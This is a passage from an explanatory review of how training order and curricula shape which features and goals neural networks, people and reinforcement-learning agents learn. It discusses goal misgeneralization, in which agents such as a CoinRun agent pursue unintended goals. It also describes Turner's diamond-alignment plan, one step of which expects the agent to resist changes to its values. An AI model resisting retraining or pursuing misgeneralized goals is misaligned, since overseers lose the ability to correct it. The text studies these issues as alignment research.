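Mingard and colleagues' result does not rule out a lasting effect of early lessons. In the two-weight model, if the starting weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, gradient descent on the ambiguous example produces exactly the same distribution of solutions as drawing weights from that curve and keeping those that fit the example. A model that has already had lessons still stays at (1, 0), because it does not start from random weights. The final data may therefore largely determine what a new network learns, but not what a previously trained network learns from the same data.

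Fine-tuning provides opposing evidence. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

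McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on pairs of sentences that contained the same words but did not follow from each other. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. In the training data, sentences that shared many words usually did follow from each other, so these pairs were cue-conflict tests of word overlap against grammar. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent across runs that had performed almost identically on ordinary tests, which showed that the runs had learned quite different rules.

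This is good evidence that small differences in training can affect which feature a model uses, but it does not separate the effect of order from that of starting weights. It also does not give a designer a way to choose the outcome, since the differences were random. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) surveyed the field in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* and concluded that researchers still have no standard way to measure how much a network's training history matters. They recommend comparing pairs of runs that start identically and differ in one respect, such as the order of two groups of examples.

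They also point out that training history can persist outside the weights. Optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past updates, which affect the next one. The influence of an old update halves about every 7 steps with a decay factor of 0.9 per step, and about every 700 steps with a factor of 0.999. A preference that remains after tens of thousands of steps is therefore probably stored in the weights.

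A reader of Hebbar and Hubinger's post suggested that the answer may also differ between kinds of training. Other readers gave conflicting examples. Language models of many sizes develop a particular mechanism for copying earlier patterns at around the same stage of training, which suggests low path dependence. But there is also evidence that earlier training can make it harder for a network to learn from new data, an effect called "ossification".

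### Critical learning periods

A child who has cataracts in infancy may never see normally, even after surgery, while an adult with cataracts usually recovers well. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille et al., 2019) reported a similar effect in image networks trained first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never became as accurate as those trained only on sharp pictures, even after plenty of further training. Blur later in training did much less harm.

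Networks trained first on upside-down pictures, by contrast, recovered when the pictures were turned the right way up, perhaps because upside-down pictures still contain the fine detail that a network has to learn to extract. An early lesson may therefore be more likely to last if it affects which information the network extracts than if it affects only how the network uses that information.

Critical periods are evidence that order matters, but Achille and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy, not a change in preferred feature. Their result also suggests that using degraded pictures to encourage a shape bias could reduce accuracy, as one of Lu and colleagues' slower diets did.

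### What order does to people

Experiments with adults can test more directly whether order affects the rule a learner adopts. Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022), in *Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization*, asked people to move a cartoon pirate to the place indicated by a coloured shape. In one version, the colour and the shape each determined one coordinate on a grid. In another, one feature determined the distance from the centre of a circle and the other determined the angle. People learned the positions for nine of the 25 coloured shapes and then had to work out the other 16, which they could do only if they had noticed that colour and shape gave separate information.

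In the second experiment, everyone in a given version learned from the same kind of set: one shape in all five colours, and one colour in all five shapes. Some people saw all the items that shared a shape and then all those that shared a colour, or the reverse. Others saw them in random order. Dekker and colleagues counted how many people followed the correct rule on new items better than someone guessing would, and ran the same test on standard neural networks:

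| Learners and task | One group, then the other | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| People, grid | 47 of 58 | 36 of 60 |
| People, circle | 57 of 62 | 48 of 60 |
| Networks, grid | 1 of 58 | 0 of 60 |
| Networks, circle | 13 of 62 | 14 of 60 |

Grouping the items helped people, clearly on the grid and less certainly on the circle (p = 0.06), but it made no difference to the networks. Both conditions used the same mix of items, so the order itself mattered for people. The table leaves out about a fifth of the participants, mainly because they had not learned the training items well enough.

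Dekker and colleagues then gave the networks a second set of weights that could switch connections on and off and that grew stronger when related things occurred together. These networks did benefit from grouped examples, on both the grid and the circle. So whether order matters depends partly on the learner, and a curriculum that works for people may not help a standard network.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* offers another explanation. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from recent examples without changing any weights, as a language model does with examples in its prompt. On this account, grouped examples help people because a run of similar items makes it easier to spot a rule in context. In-weight learning, which changes the weights gradually, tends to benefit from mixed examples instead. If that is right,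 standard networks gained nothing from grouping because they had only in-weight learning.

People's rules can also depend on which part of a rule they meet first. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, 330 people across two experiments had to work out how the stripes and spots on one object changed another. When the lessons built up from part of the rule to the whole, 44.7 per cent of people's predictions about new cases matched the true rule, compared with 22.6 per cent under a different curriculum. The lessons allowed more than one answer for the new cases, so the lower score reflects a different generalization more than a failure to learn.

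A curriculum can change the rules people use without making their predictions more accurate. Dekker (2021), in *Training curricula and structured representations in human and machine learning*, had people predict the weather from symbols, each of which made rain or sun more likely. Some learned about the symbols one at a time, while others saw several together from the start. In the first experiment, the one-at-a-time group scored slightly higher on the final test (61 per cent against 56). The advantage disappeared when Dekker repeated the experiment in the laboratory, and it did not appear consistently in five further experiments.

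The two groups did seem to combine the symbols differently. Most people seemed to rely on the few most informative symbols and ignore the rest. After one-at-a-time training, people's choices were more often consistent with simply counting how many symbols pointed to rain and how many to sun. The counting rule best explained people's choices in one curriculum that introduced symbols in pairs, where the two symbols were equally informative but pointed to opposite outcomes.

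Dekker inferred these rules by fitting mathematical models to people's choices, which is less direct than a cue-conflict test. The lessons also differed in their mix of examples, so the results are not evidence about order alone. But a researcher who compared only the final scores would have concluded that the curriculum did nothing. Most experiments on ordering neural networks' training data have compared only final scores, so they could have missed a similar change in the features the networks used.

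## Teaching language models which regularities to extend

A language model's score on ordinary test sentences may not show which rule it has learned, as McCoy, Min and Linzen found with 100 copies of BERT. Linguists can identify the rule with a cue-conflict test, which uses sentences where two rules of grammar give different answers. If the model has already learned from other text, they can vary that text and see whether the model learns a different rule.

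### Moving the right verb

*How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) used the standard version of the test, in which a model learns to turn statements into yes-or-no questions. For example, "The dog will chase the cat" becomes "Will the dog chase the cat?" The model might learn to move the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "will" or "can") to the front of the sentence, or it might learn to move the main clause's auxiliary. In every training example the first auxiliary is also the main clause's auxiliary, so both rules give the right question.

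The test sentences have an extra clause attached to the subject, as in "The dog that can bark will sleep." The first auxiliary is now "can", and the main one is "will":

| Rule | Question |
|---|---|
| Move the first auxiliary | Can the dog that bark will sleep? |
| Move the main auxiliary | Will the dog that can bark sleep? |

Only the second question is grammatical English. To produce it, a model has to treat "the dog that can bark" as a unit, which requires representing the structure of the sentence. The other rule only requires finding the first auxiliary.

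Mueller and Linzen cite earlier experiments in which networks trained only on ambiguous examples did not follow sentence structure. Some models pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text did follow it after fine-tuning on the same kind of examples, so their preference seems to have come from the pretraining text.

### Representing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how much pretraining such a preference requires. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

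They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two groups that differed in two properties. In one task, every sentence in the first group had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the second group had neither property. The verb is harder to use because looking for "-ing" anywhere in the sentence isn't enough. "Cats who eat mice are purring" has a main verb ending in "-ing", but "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not. Each test sentence had only one of the two properties. There were 20 such tasks, each pairing one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features, such as sentence length or capitalization.

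Warstadt and colleagues checked that the models could use each feature when it was the only one that predicted the answer. Most could after only 1 million words of pretraining, although two of the linguistic features took about 100 million. But when a surface feature worked equally well, all the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly relied on it. Only the public model regularly preferred linguistic features, and it still relied on surface features much of the time. The models therefore needed over a thousand times as much text to prefer the easier linguistic features as to represent them.

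Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a few of the ambiguous fine-tuning examples with informative ones, in which only the linguistic feature gave the right answer. They tried 10, 30 and 100 informative examples in every 10,000:

| Words of pretraining | Informative examples per 10,000 at which linguistic features began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
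| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already close to even with none |

Pretraining can therefore help a designer even when it doesn't reverse a model's preference, because it reduces the number of examples needed to correct the model later. The models with little pretraining may have memorized their informative examples as exceptions, as Shah and colleagues' networks apparently did.

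The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, because the public model also learned from news, web pages and stories, while the others had only Wikipedia and self-published books. Its preference could partly reflect those kinds of text or, since it was a single model, the particular training run. The preference also depended on the pair of features. Most models ignored sentence length without any help, but strongly favoured capitalization.

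### Speech to children

If the kind of text matters, a designer might get the same preference from much less of it. Mueller and Linzen pretrained small models on 5 million words of speech to children, or on larger amounts of Wikipedia and web text. They fine-tuned each model on the ambiguous questions, then counted how often it began a test question with the main auxiliary:

| Pretraining text | Words | Main auxiliary first |
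|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 5 million | 73% |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | 46% |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Wikipedia and speech to children | 105 million | 20% |
| Web text | 100 million | 67% |
| Web text and speech to children | 105 million | 60% |

All of these models had the same design. In every other model size that Mueller and Linzen tried, training on speech to children also worked better than training on 10 million words of Wikipedia. They suggest that the small vocabulary of this speech lets a model see each word in more contexts, and that its short sentences make the structure easier to work out, but they did not vary vocabulary and sentence length separately. Parents also ask children many questions, so the models may simply have had more practice with questions than Wikipedia provides.

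The size of the advantage is uncertain. Mueller and Linzen chose the length of pretraining that worked best for speech to children on these same tests, then used that length for the Wikipedia models in the first comparison. They also pretrained each model only once and repeated only the fine-tuning, which may be why the Wikipedia score fell when the text grew from 10 million to 100 million words. The score rose above 50 per cent with 1 billion words. A second test, on turning active sentences into passive ones, hardly separated the larger collections of text because nearly all the models trained on them passed.

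Adding child-directed speech to the larger collections didn't help, and the small drops in the table were not significant. Child-directed speech made up only about a twentieth of the combined text, and Mueller and Linzen suspect that the styles were too different for the model to learn consistently from both. They proposed training on child-directed speech until the preference for structure appeared, and only then moving on to ordinary text. They knew of no one who had tested this order.

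### Short sentences first

Starting with simple language can change what a model learns without making it more like a human learner. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) trained networks on 96 artificial languages that differed only in word order. Some put the verb last, like Japanese, and others put it between the subject and object, like English. Each language had 80,000 training sentences of three to eight words. The researchers presented these either in random order or in six stages, from shortest to longest, mixing in a few sentences from earlier stages to prevent forgetting.

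The schedule changed which languages the networks predicted most accurately. For one type of network, the LSTM, the two conditions produced almost unrelated rankings of the 96 languages on short test sentences, with a correlation of 0.04. Different training runs of the same network under the same condition produced more similar rankings.

El-Naggar and colleagues then asked whether the word orders that were easiest for the networks were also the most common among the world's languages. A match would support the idea that what learners find easy shapes languages. Training on short sentences first mostly weakened the match, although common orders still helped the networks with the longest test sentences. Training this way also made the networks worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. On a test of spotting verbs of the wrong type, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 85 to 78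 per cent.

El-Naggar and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about people. If children learn from short sentences first, earlier studies may have overestimated the match, but length may be too crude a measure of what children find simple. The comparison also involved more than order. Each of the first five stages lasted two passes through its sentences, while the last, made up mostly of eight-word sentences, continued until the network stopped improving. The networks in the staged condition therefore finished with a long period of training on a narrow set of sentences.

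### Brackets before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used a two-stage plan like the one Mueller and Linzen had proposed, but started with an artificial language of brackets. Every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket later in the string, though pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". English has similar long-distance links. In "The dog that the cats chase sleeps", the subject "dog" pairs with the verb "sleeps", with another subject and verb in between. Hu and colleagues hoped that a model trained first on brackets would learn such links in English faster.

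A model with a billion parameters trained briefly on bracket strings and then on ordinary web text. It needed 1.10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total to predict English as well as a model trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English alone. That is 33 per cent fewer tokens, and each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

Several comparisons, mostly with a smaller model, suggest that the structure of the brackets was responsible for the benefit. Random strings in the first stage made the later model worse, and so did a language in which the second half of each string copied the first, even though that language also has long-distance links. When Hu and colleagues generated strings with the same short-range statistics as the bracket language but without its rule, the benefit was smaller. Extra English in the first stage helped less than the brackets and, unlike them,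 did not improve accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

After the bracket stage, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the model's attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) that mattered most for brackets. After training the full model on English, they switched off the other half. The model predicted English much better with the remaining heads than with a random half, so it was still using what it had learned from brackets.

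However, training on more than about 30 million tokens of the best bracket language made the smaller model worse at English, and brackets lowered accuracy on some types of grammatical sentence even as the average rose. Hu and colleagues never mixed the brackets into the English, and acknowledge that this might have worked better. Their results therefore show that the effects of early training can persist, but not that the training has to come early. They also measured how well the models handled grammar overall, rather than which of two rules the models would extend from ambiguous examples.

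### Distilling a prior through many small tasks

The bracket lessons influence a model's later preferences only indirectly. McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to specify the preference in advance and train it into a network. They started with a Bayesian model whose prior, or set of starting probabilities, favours languages with short rules. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, because its whole rule is "repeat AB". They then trained an LSTM in 25,000 episodes, each with four steps:

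1. Draw a language at random from the prior.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on some strings from that language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy would make fewer errors after the same training.

The original network's weights become a starting point from which it can learn many languages quickly, without first having to master any one of them. This is meta-learning, or learning to learn. It resembles the toddlers' lessons, in which what carries over from each category is supposed to help with the next.

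McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 artificial languages. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian learner to reach the same score, while the specially trained network came close to the Bayesian learner. On 8.6 million words of English speech to children, the special training barely improved next-word prediction. Perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, fell from 19.75 to 19.66. The benefit was larger with less English to learn from. In an earlier version of the article, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) report a fall from 57.4 to 51.2 for a small network with a thirty-second of the data.

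McCoy and Griffiths removed one component of the prior at a time to find out whether they had taught the preference they intended. Without the component for repetition, networks were worse at new artificial languages that required repetition, as expected. The effects on English were harder to predict. Another component, which makes separate parts of a string match, was supposed to be why the networks became better at predicting a sentence they had just seen. Removing it did not affect this improvement, but made the networks worse at sentences with several nested phrases. A designer who uses this method can apparently control a network's preferences on tasks like those in its lessons, but has much less control on other tasks. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) extended the method to learning concepts from a few examples.

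Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue that the network learned useful mechanisms, such as a way to count, rather than an expectation that simple rules are more likely. They got similar results from lessons that did not favour simple languages, and found that a single well-chosen language could help as much as 5,000 different ones. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that has trouble counting. If they are right, the lessons made certain features more available. This could still change which rule a network uses, but a designer would need to choose lessons according to the mechanisms the lessons build.

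*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method only sets the network's starting weights. Nothing in later training rewards the network for keeping the preference, and McCoy and Griffiths stopped that training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued it, the networks fitted their training strings better and better but became worse at predicting new ones. The taught preference faded much as it did in the two-weight model with weight decay, though here the later training data were very limited.

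Well and colleagues also looked at strings made of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 examples, each with at most 16 As, the network had a perfect score on the measure McCoy and Griffiths used, which covers only the 25 most common strings. But it could predict where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 As. Even training on 100,000 examples raised that limit only to 45, while a learner that had found the rule would have no limit. The network had generalized well beyond its examples without learning the intended rule.

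### Learning which sources are reliable

Early text can also affect how much a model learns from later statements. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned a language model on questions about famous people, with a random alias in place of each name. Other training examples were statements linking an alias to a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag representing the statement's source. Statements with one tag were always consistent with the answers to the questions (for example, "What did xyz do?" had the answer "Queen"), while those with a second tag were always inconsistent with them.

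In a second stage, the model saw statements about new aliases, some with one tag and some with the other, but no questions about them. Nothing in this stage indicated whether a statement was true, and treating the two tags differently did not help the model predict its training text. Yet when Krasheninnikov and colleagues later asked about the new aliases, the model's answers agreed more often with statements that had the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions.

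This closely matches second-order generalization. A toddler can infer from the phrase "this is a" that shape will probably matter for a name they have never heard, and the model could infer from the tag that a statement about an unfamiliar alias would probably be useful. However, the model's rule covered only two particular tags, and it is not clear exactly what it had learned about them. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. It may have learned mainly to disregard the unreliable tag, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain the result, which did not recur when they combined the two stages into one.

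The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size. It was weaker with larger batches and nearly disappeared when each update used the whole dataset, though the model then did worse on everything. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that small batches favour weights for which learning from a reliable statement also improves the answers to related questions, but their evidence for this is inconclusive. They reproduced the effect in a small language model without pretraining and in an image network, but only with artificial data.

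Krasheninnikov and colleagues also made the tags less reliable. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it. When it was right 95 per cent of the time, the model's answers followed false statements with the good tag more than true statements with the bad one, even though the model had also seen questions and answers that showed which statements were true. A source that is usually right could therefore lead a model to absorb its errors. They warn that models might absorb common misunderstandings and conspiracy theories in the same way if enough of the training text appears to support them.

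## Teaching reward-trained agents which goal to pursue

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can do more damage than an image classifier that mislabels a picture, because the agent may pursue that goal competently.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards for some of the results. Training adjusts the agent's network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The designer chooses what to reward, but the rewards an agent receives in training can fit several goals, just as a set of red circles fits several meanings of "dax".

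### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. The coin was at the right-hand end of all 100,000 training levels, so going for the coin and going right earned the same reward.

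Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same example, distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give the system is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. The reward in CoinRun was exactly what the designers intended, so misspecification did not cause the agent's failure.

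A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels. This figure overstates how much the agent pursues coins, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.5 per cent of levels, and the trained agent's small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

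Langosco and colleagues' agent went for the coin far more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had it in a random place, and larger shares helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes needed more variation. A mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept relying on location until the cheese was moved around within quite a large region near the corner.

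Without informative levels, good performance in training does not guarantee that an agent has learned the intended goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two goals that call for the same best actions in every training situation. It proves that if training can produce any capable agent that earns the most reward, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The proof does not show how likely this is, which depends on what is easier for the network to learn.

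Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would favour colour or shape by training it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then giving it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The word-learning agent of Hill and colleagues also favoured colour when its vocabulary was balanced between colour and shape words.

An agent's goal can also be hard to read from its network. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. An actor that sought the places the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall, so someone who examined only the critic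 would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Sometimes the mistaken goal is a means to the intended one. In another game, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more rewards. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a related distraction in a language model that received its goal in a prompt. The model always fetched a key when it needed one to unlock a door, but useless goal-like objects also influenced its behaviour. The paper suggests that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games.

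### Choosing levels by regret

A designer who knows that an agent might confuse coins with the end of the level can simply move some coins. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find informative levels without knowing which wrong goal the agent might learn. It selects levels by regret, the amount by which the agent falls short of the best achievable reward:

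regret on a level = best achievable expected reward − the agent's expected reward.

Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, which is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets the following results:

| Level | Best achievable reward | Mouse's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
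| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If none of the 1,000 levels has its cheese walled off, the mouse averages 0.99 points. That is only 0.01 below the maximum, so ordinary training might stop there. A program that selects levels with high regret will pick the ten levels with the cheese elsewhere, and keep picking such levels until the mouse goes for the cheese. Selecting levels with low reward would work less well, because it would also pick levels with walled-off cheese, from which the mouse can learn nothing.

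The aim of this kind of training is minimax regret, which means finding the agent whose largest regret is as small as possible:

minimize over agents [ maximum over levels of regret(agent, level) ].

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved two results about agents trained to nearly the best possible score, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is average reward, an agent that pursues the wrong goal, such as the corner-seeking mouse, can pass as fully trained when the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best score. This can't happen if the score is minimax regret. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle get the best possible reward on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. An agent whose maximum regret is at most 0.01 therefore falls short of the best possible reward by at most 0.01 on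 any level, and on average over any mix of levels it later meets.

The guarantee covers only levels that the program can choose, and it assumes that the reward is right on all of them. The method can reveal that a mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, but only because the designer has already specified that cheese earns the point there too. Similarly, in the dax example, a teacher could find the blue circle automatically but would still need someone to say what it is called.

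Practical methods also have to rely on estimates of regret and an imperfect search for levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods in three maze games, varying the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from a wrong one. When they drew levels at random, agents in two games learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10 per cent of the training levels separated the two goals. In the third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 per cent was enough.

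They compared this with prioritized level replay, which stores levels with high estimated regret and reuses them, and with ACCEL, which also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of these methods succeeded when only 1 per cent of levels separated the goals. ACCEL worked best with an algorithm that calculated the highest achievable reward exactly. This combination performed well in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

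The highest achievable reward is usually impossible to calculate exactly, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest score the agent had ever reached on a level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than training on random levels in a game with keys and chests, where the separating levels had ten keys but only three chests. If an agent has never opened more than one chest on such a level, one chest counts as the best possible score and the estimated regret is zero. The method then skips the level, even though the agent has a lot to learn from it.

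The methods also did poorly when separating levels were extremely rare, since prioritized level replay can only reuse levels it has already drawn. ACCEL could succeed even when the original levels included no separating levels, as long as its edits could create them. These comparisons all involve different mixes of levels, so they don't show whether the order of levels matters.

### Predicting explanations

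A designer may be unable to create levels that separate the goals. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) supplied the missing information in words instead, in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. Their agent entered a room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. In training, the correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature.

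Some agents also had to predict explanations during training. When facing an object, an agent had to describe the object's relevant property, and after choosing, it had to explain why the choice was right or wrong. The explanations for each agent mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. The explanations did not change the rewards, and the agent did not receive them in the test.

Agents given no explanations mostly relied on colour. Agents given explanations relied more than 85 per cent of the time on whichever feature the explanations described. Each condition had only three training runs, but the effect was large and appeared for all three features.

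The explanations may work partly by counteracting gradient starvation. An agent can earn every reward using colour alone, but it has to extract shape to predict that an object is a triangle. Colour does not help with that prediction because the combinations of colour and shape varied between episodes. This would explain why the agent learned to extract shape, but not why it then used shape to choose.

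Related tests show that only some kinds of extra information help. Agents gained nothing from receiving explanations as input, perhaps because they could ignore them. Explanations that described objects in the room but were unrelated to the agent's behaviour helped less than relevant ones, and random explanations did not help. Lampinen and colleagues also tried a curriculum in which the agent first learned properties, for example by choosing a blue object when it received the word "blue", but this was less effective than explanations.

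In another experiment, only agents that predicted explanations learned to create informative examples for themselves. Agents had three trials to find out which kind of oddness earned a reward, using a magic wand to change an object's colour, shape or texture. A fourth trial, worth ten times as much, then tested what they had found out. The explanations named the relevant feature in each training episode, so the agents that predicted them had much more help than the rewards alone would have given.

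Language also changed what toddlers learned from the same toys in Smith and colleagues' study. The toddlers formed a general preference for shape only if they heard names while playing with the same-shape toys. But a name like "dax" does not refer to shape, so the child had to notice what the two daxes had in common. An explanation identifies the relevant feature, so it is closer to the lessons of Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues, in which the experimenter said that an object was not a kiv because it could not cut.

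The toddlers also had informative examples, while the agents' training never separated the features. But the toddlers applied their rule to new names after a few short lessons, whereas the agents needed many repetitions and were tested on the same odd-one-out task they had practised.

### A plan to make an agent value diamonds

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed using early training to give an agent a goal that would last as it became more capable. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how this might work for an AI meant to make lots of diamonds. Turner chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and counts the plan as a success even if the AI kills everyone. It has five main steps:

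1. Train a large network on broad data, then have it imitate people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds. The network should come to have a concept of a diamond much like a person's.
2. Reward the agent for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object. It should learn to approach whatever it recognizes as a diamond.
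3. Set it harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess. Each ends with the agent near a diamond, where it receives a reward.
4. Continue until the agent understands its own training. It should then try to prevent changes that would make it care less about diamonds, because they would lead to fewer diamonds.
5. The agent resolves conflicts among its various values and settles on a stable set in which diamonds matter most.

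Turner stresses that many of the details are invented and will turn out to be wrong. The aim was to show that ordinary methods might work and that researchers can study the remaining problems.

The first two steps depend on the trainer knowing which features the agent represents. A sapphire and five chairs rule out the goals "approach gems" and "approach objects", but not a goal that nobody has thought of. Turner suggests examining the network's internal activity and designing scenes in which only the diamond feature gives the right answer. To do that, the trainer would have to recognize the diamond feature and know which other features could compete with it.

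In the second step, Turner wants the agent to form its preference for diamonds before it can understand its training and behave well just to avoid being changed. The third step relies on path dependence. As the agent learns more about the world, it will form new concepts that could also guide it to rewards, but Turner expects them to get little reinforcement because the diamond concept already earns the reward. In the fourth step, the preference must last until the agent can protect it.

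One reader doubted that path dependence would be strong enough in large networks, where each update makes a smaller change, but noted that larger networks usually also get more data. The reader also found it too good to be true that training's departures from ideal Bayesian learning would be exactly what designers need. Turner replied that this was not a reason the plan would fail, and that effective learning methods might well have useful properties.

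### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the diamond problem originated, argued that the plan would fail for several reasons. He said that an agent rewarded only for reaching diamonds would not become very intelligent, and that the harder tasks needed to make it intelligent would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world. Turner answered that the curriculum already includes tasks that require thought, and that it is fine for the agent to have other values too.

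Soares also expected the agent to pick up goals that resemble the intended one, such as seeking glittering things, or being near diamonds instead of having diamonds exist. Turner agreed that this was one of the main ways the plan could fail, but thought fairly simple measures might prevent it. He also expected occasional mistaken rewards to do little harm. Another critic pointed out that if people's mistakes follow a simple pattern, the agent could learn it. The minimax-regret method has the same weakness, because it also needs correct rewards on the unusual cases.

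They disagreed most sharply about what happens when the agent reflects on its values. Soares argued that the result depends heavily on how the agent resolves conflicts, and that the strongest impulse need not win. For example, someone may love mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection side with the unease. Turner replied that an agent that bases its decisions mainly on diamonds would reject any change that led to fewer of them. This is plausible if diamonds already dominate its decisions when it starts to reflect, but the earlier steps have to bring that about. Turner accepted that the process could be sensitive and needs a better theory.

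Soares's last objection was that the original problem was to build an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, and that solving it would teach researchers how to direct an AI at a goal in general. Turner was not trying to solve that problem. He thinks an AI that maximizes a single quantity would be extremely hard to build and is the wrong thing to aim for.

### Two goals in succession

Experiments can test whether an early goal survives later training, at least in simple agents. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing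 both objects in a maze and recording which the agent reached first.

After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first goal, even if the second goal did not share them. When the two goals had a feature in common, the agents valued that feature more, and the second goal's new feature much less, than they would have otherwise. Reversing the order of two such goals could greatly change an agent's final preferences.

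Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that tracks a few numbers standing for an agent's preferences. A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose each feature has a value, starting at zero, and training raises the values of the goal's two features equally until they add up to 1:

| Training so far | Red | Cross | Diamond shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red crosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
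| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Because red already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins, the diamond shape gains only 0.25. If the second goal had been a black diamond, the shape would have gained 0.5. The agent in the last row would prefer a red cross to a red diamond, even though its latest training rewarded only red diamonds. Training in the opposite order would reverse this preference.

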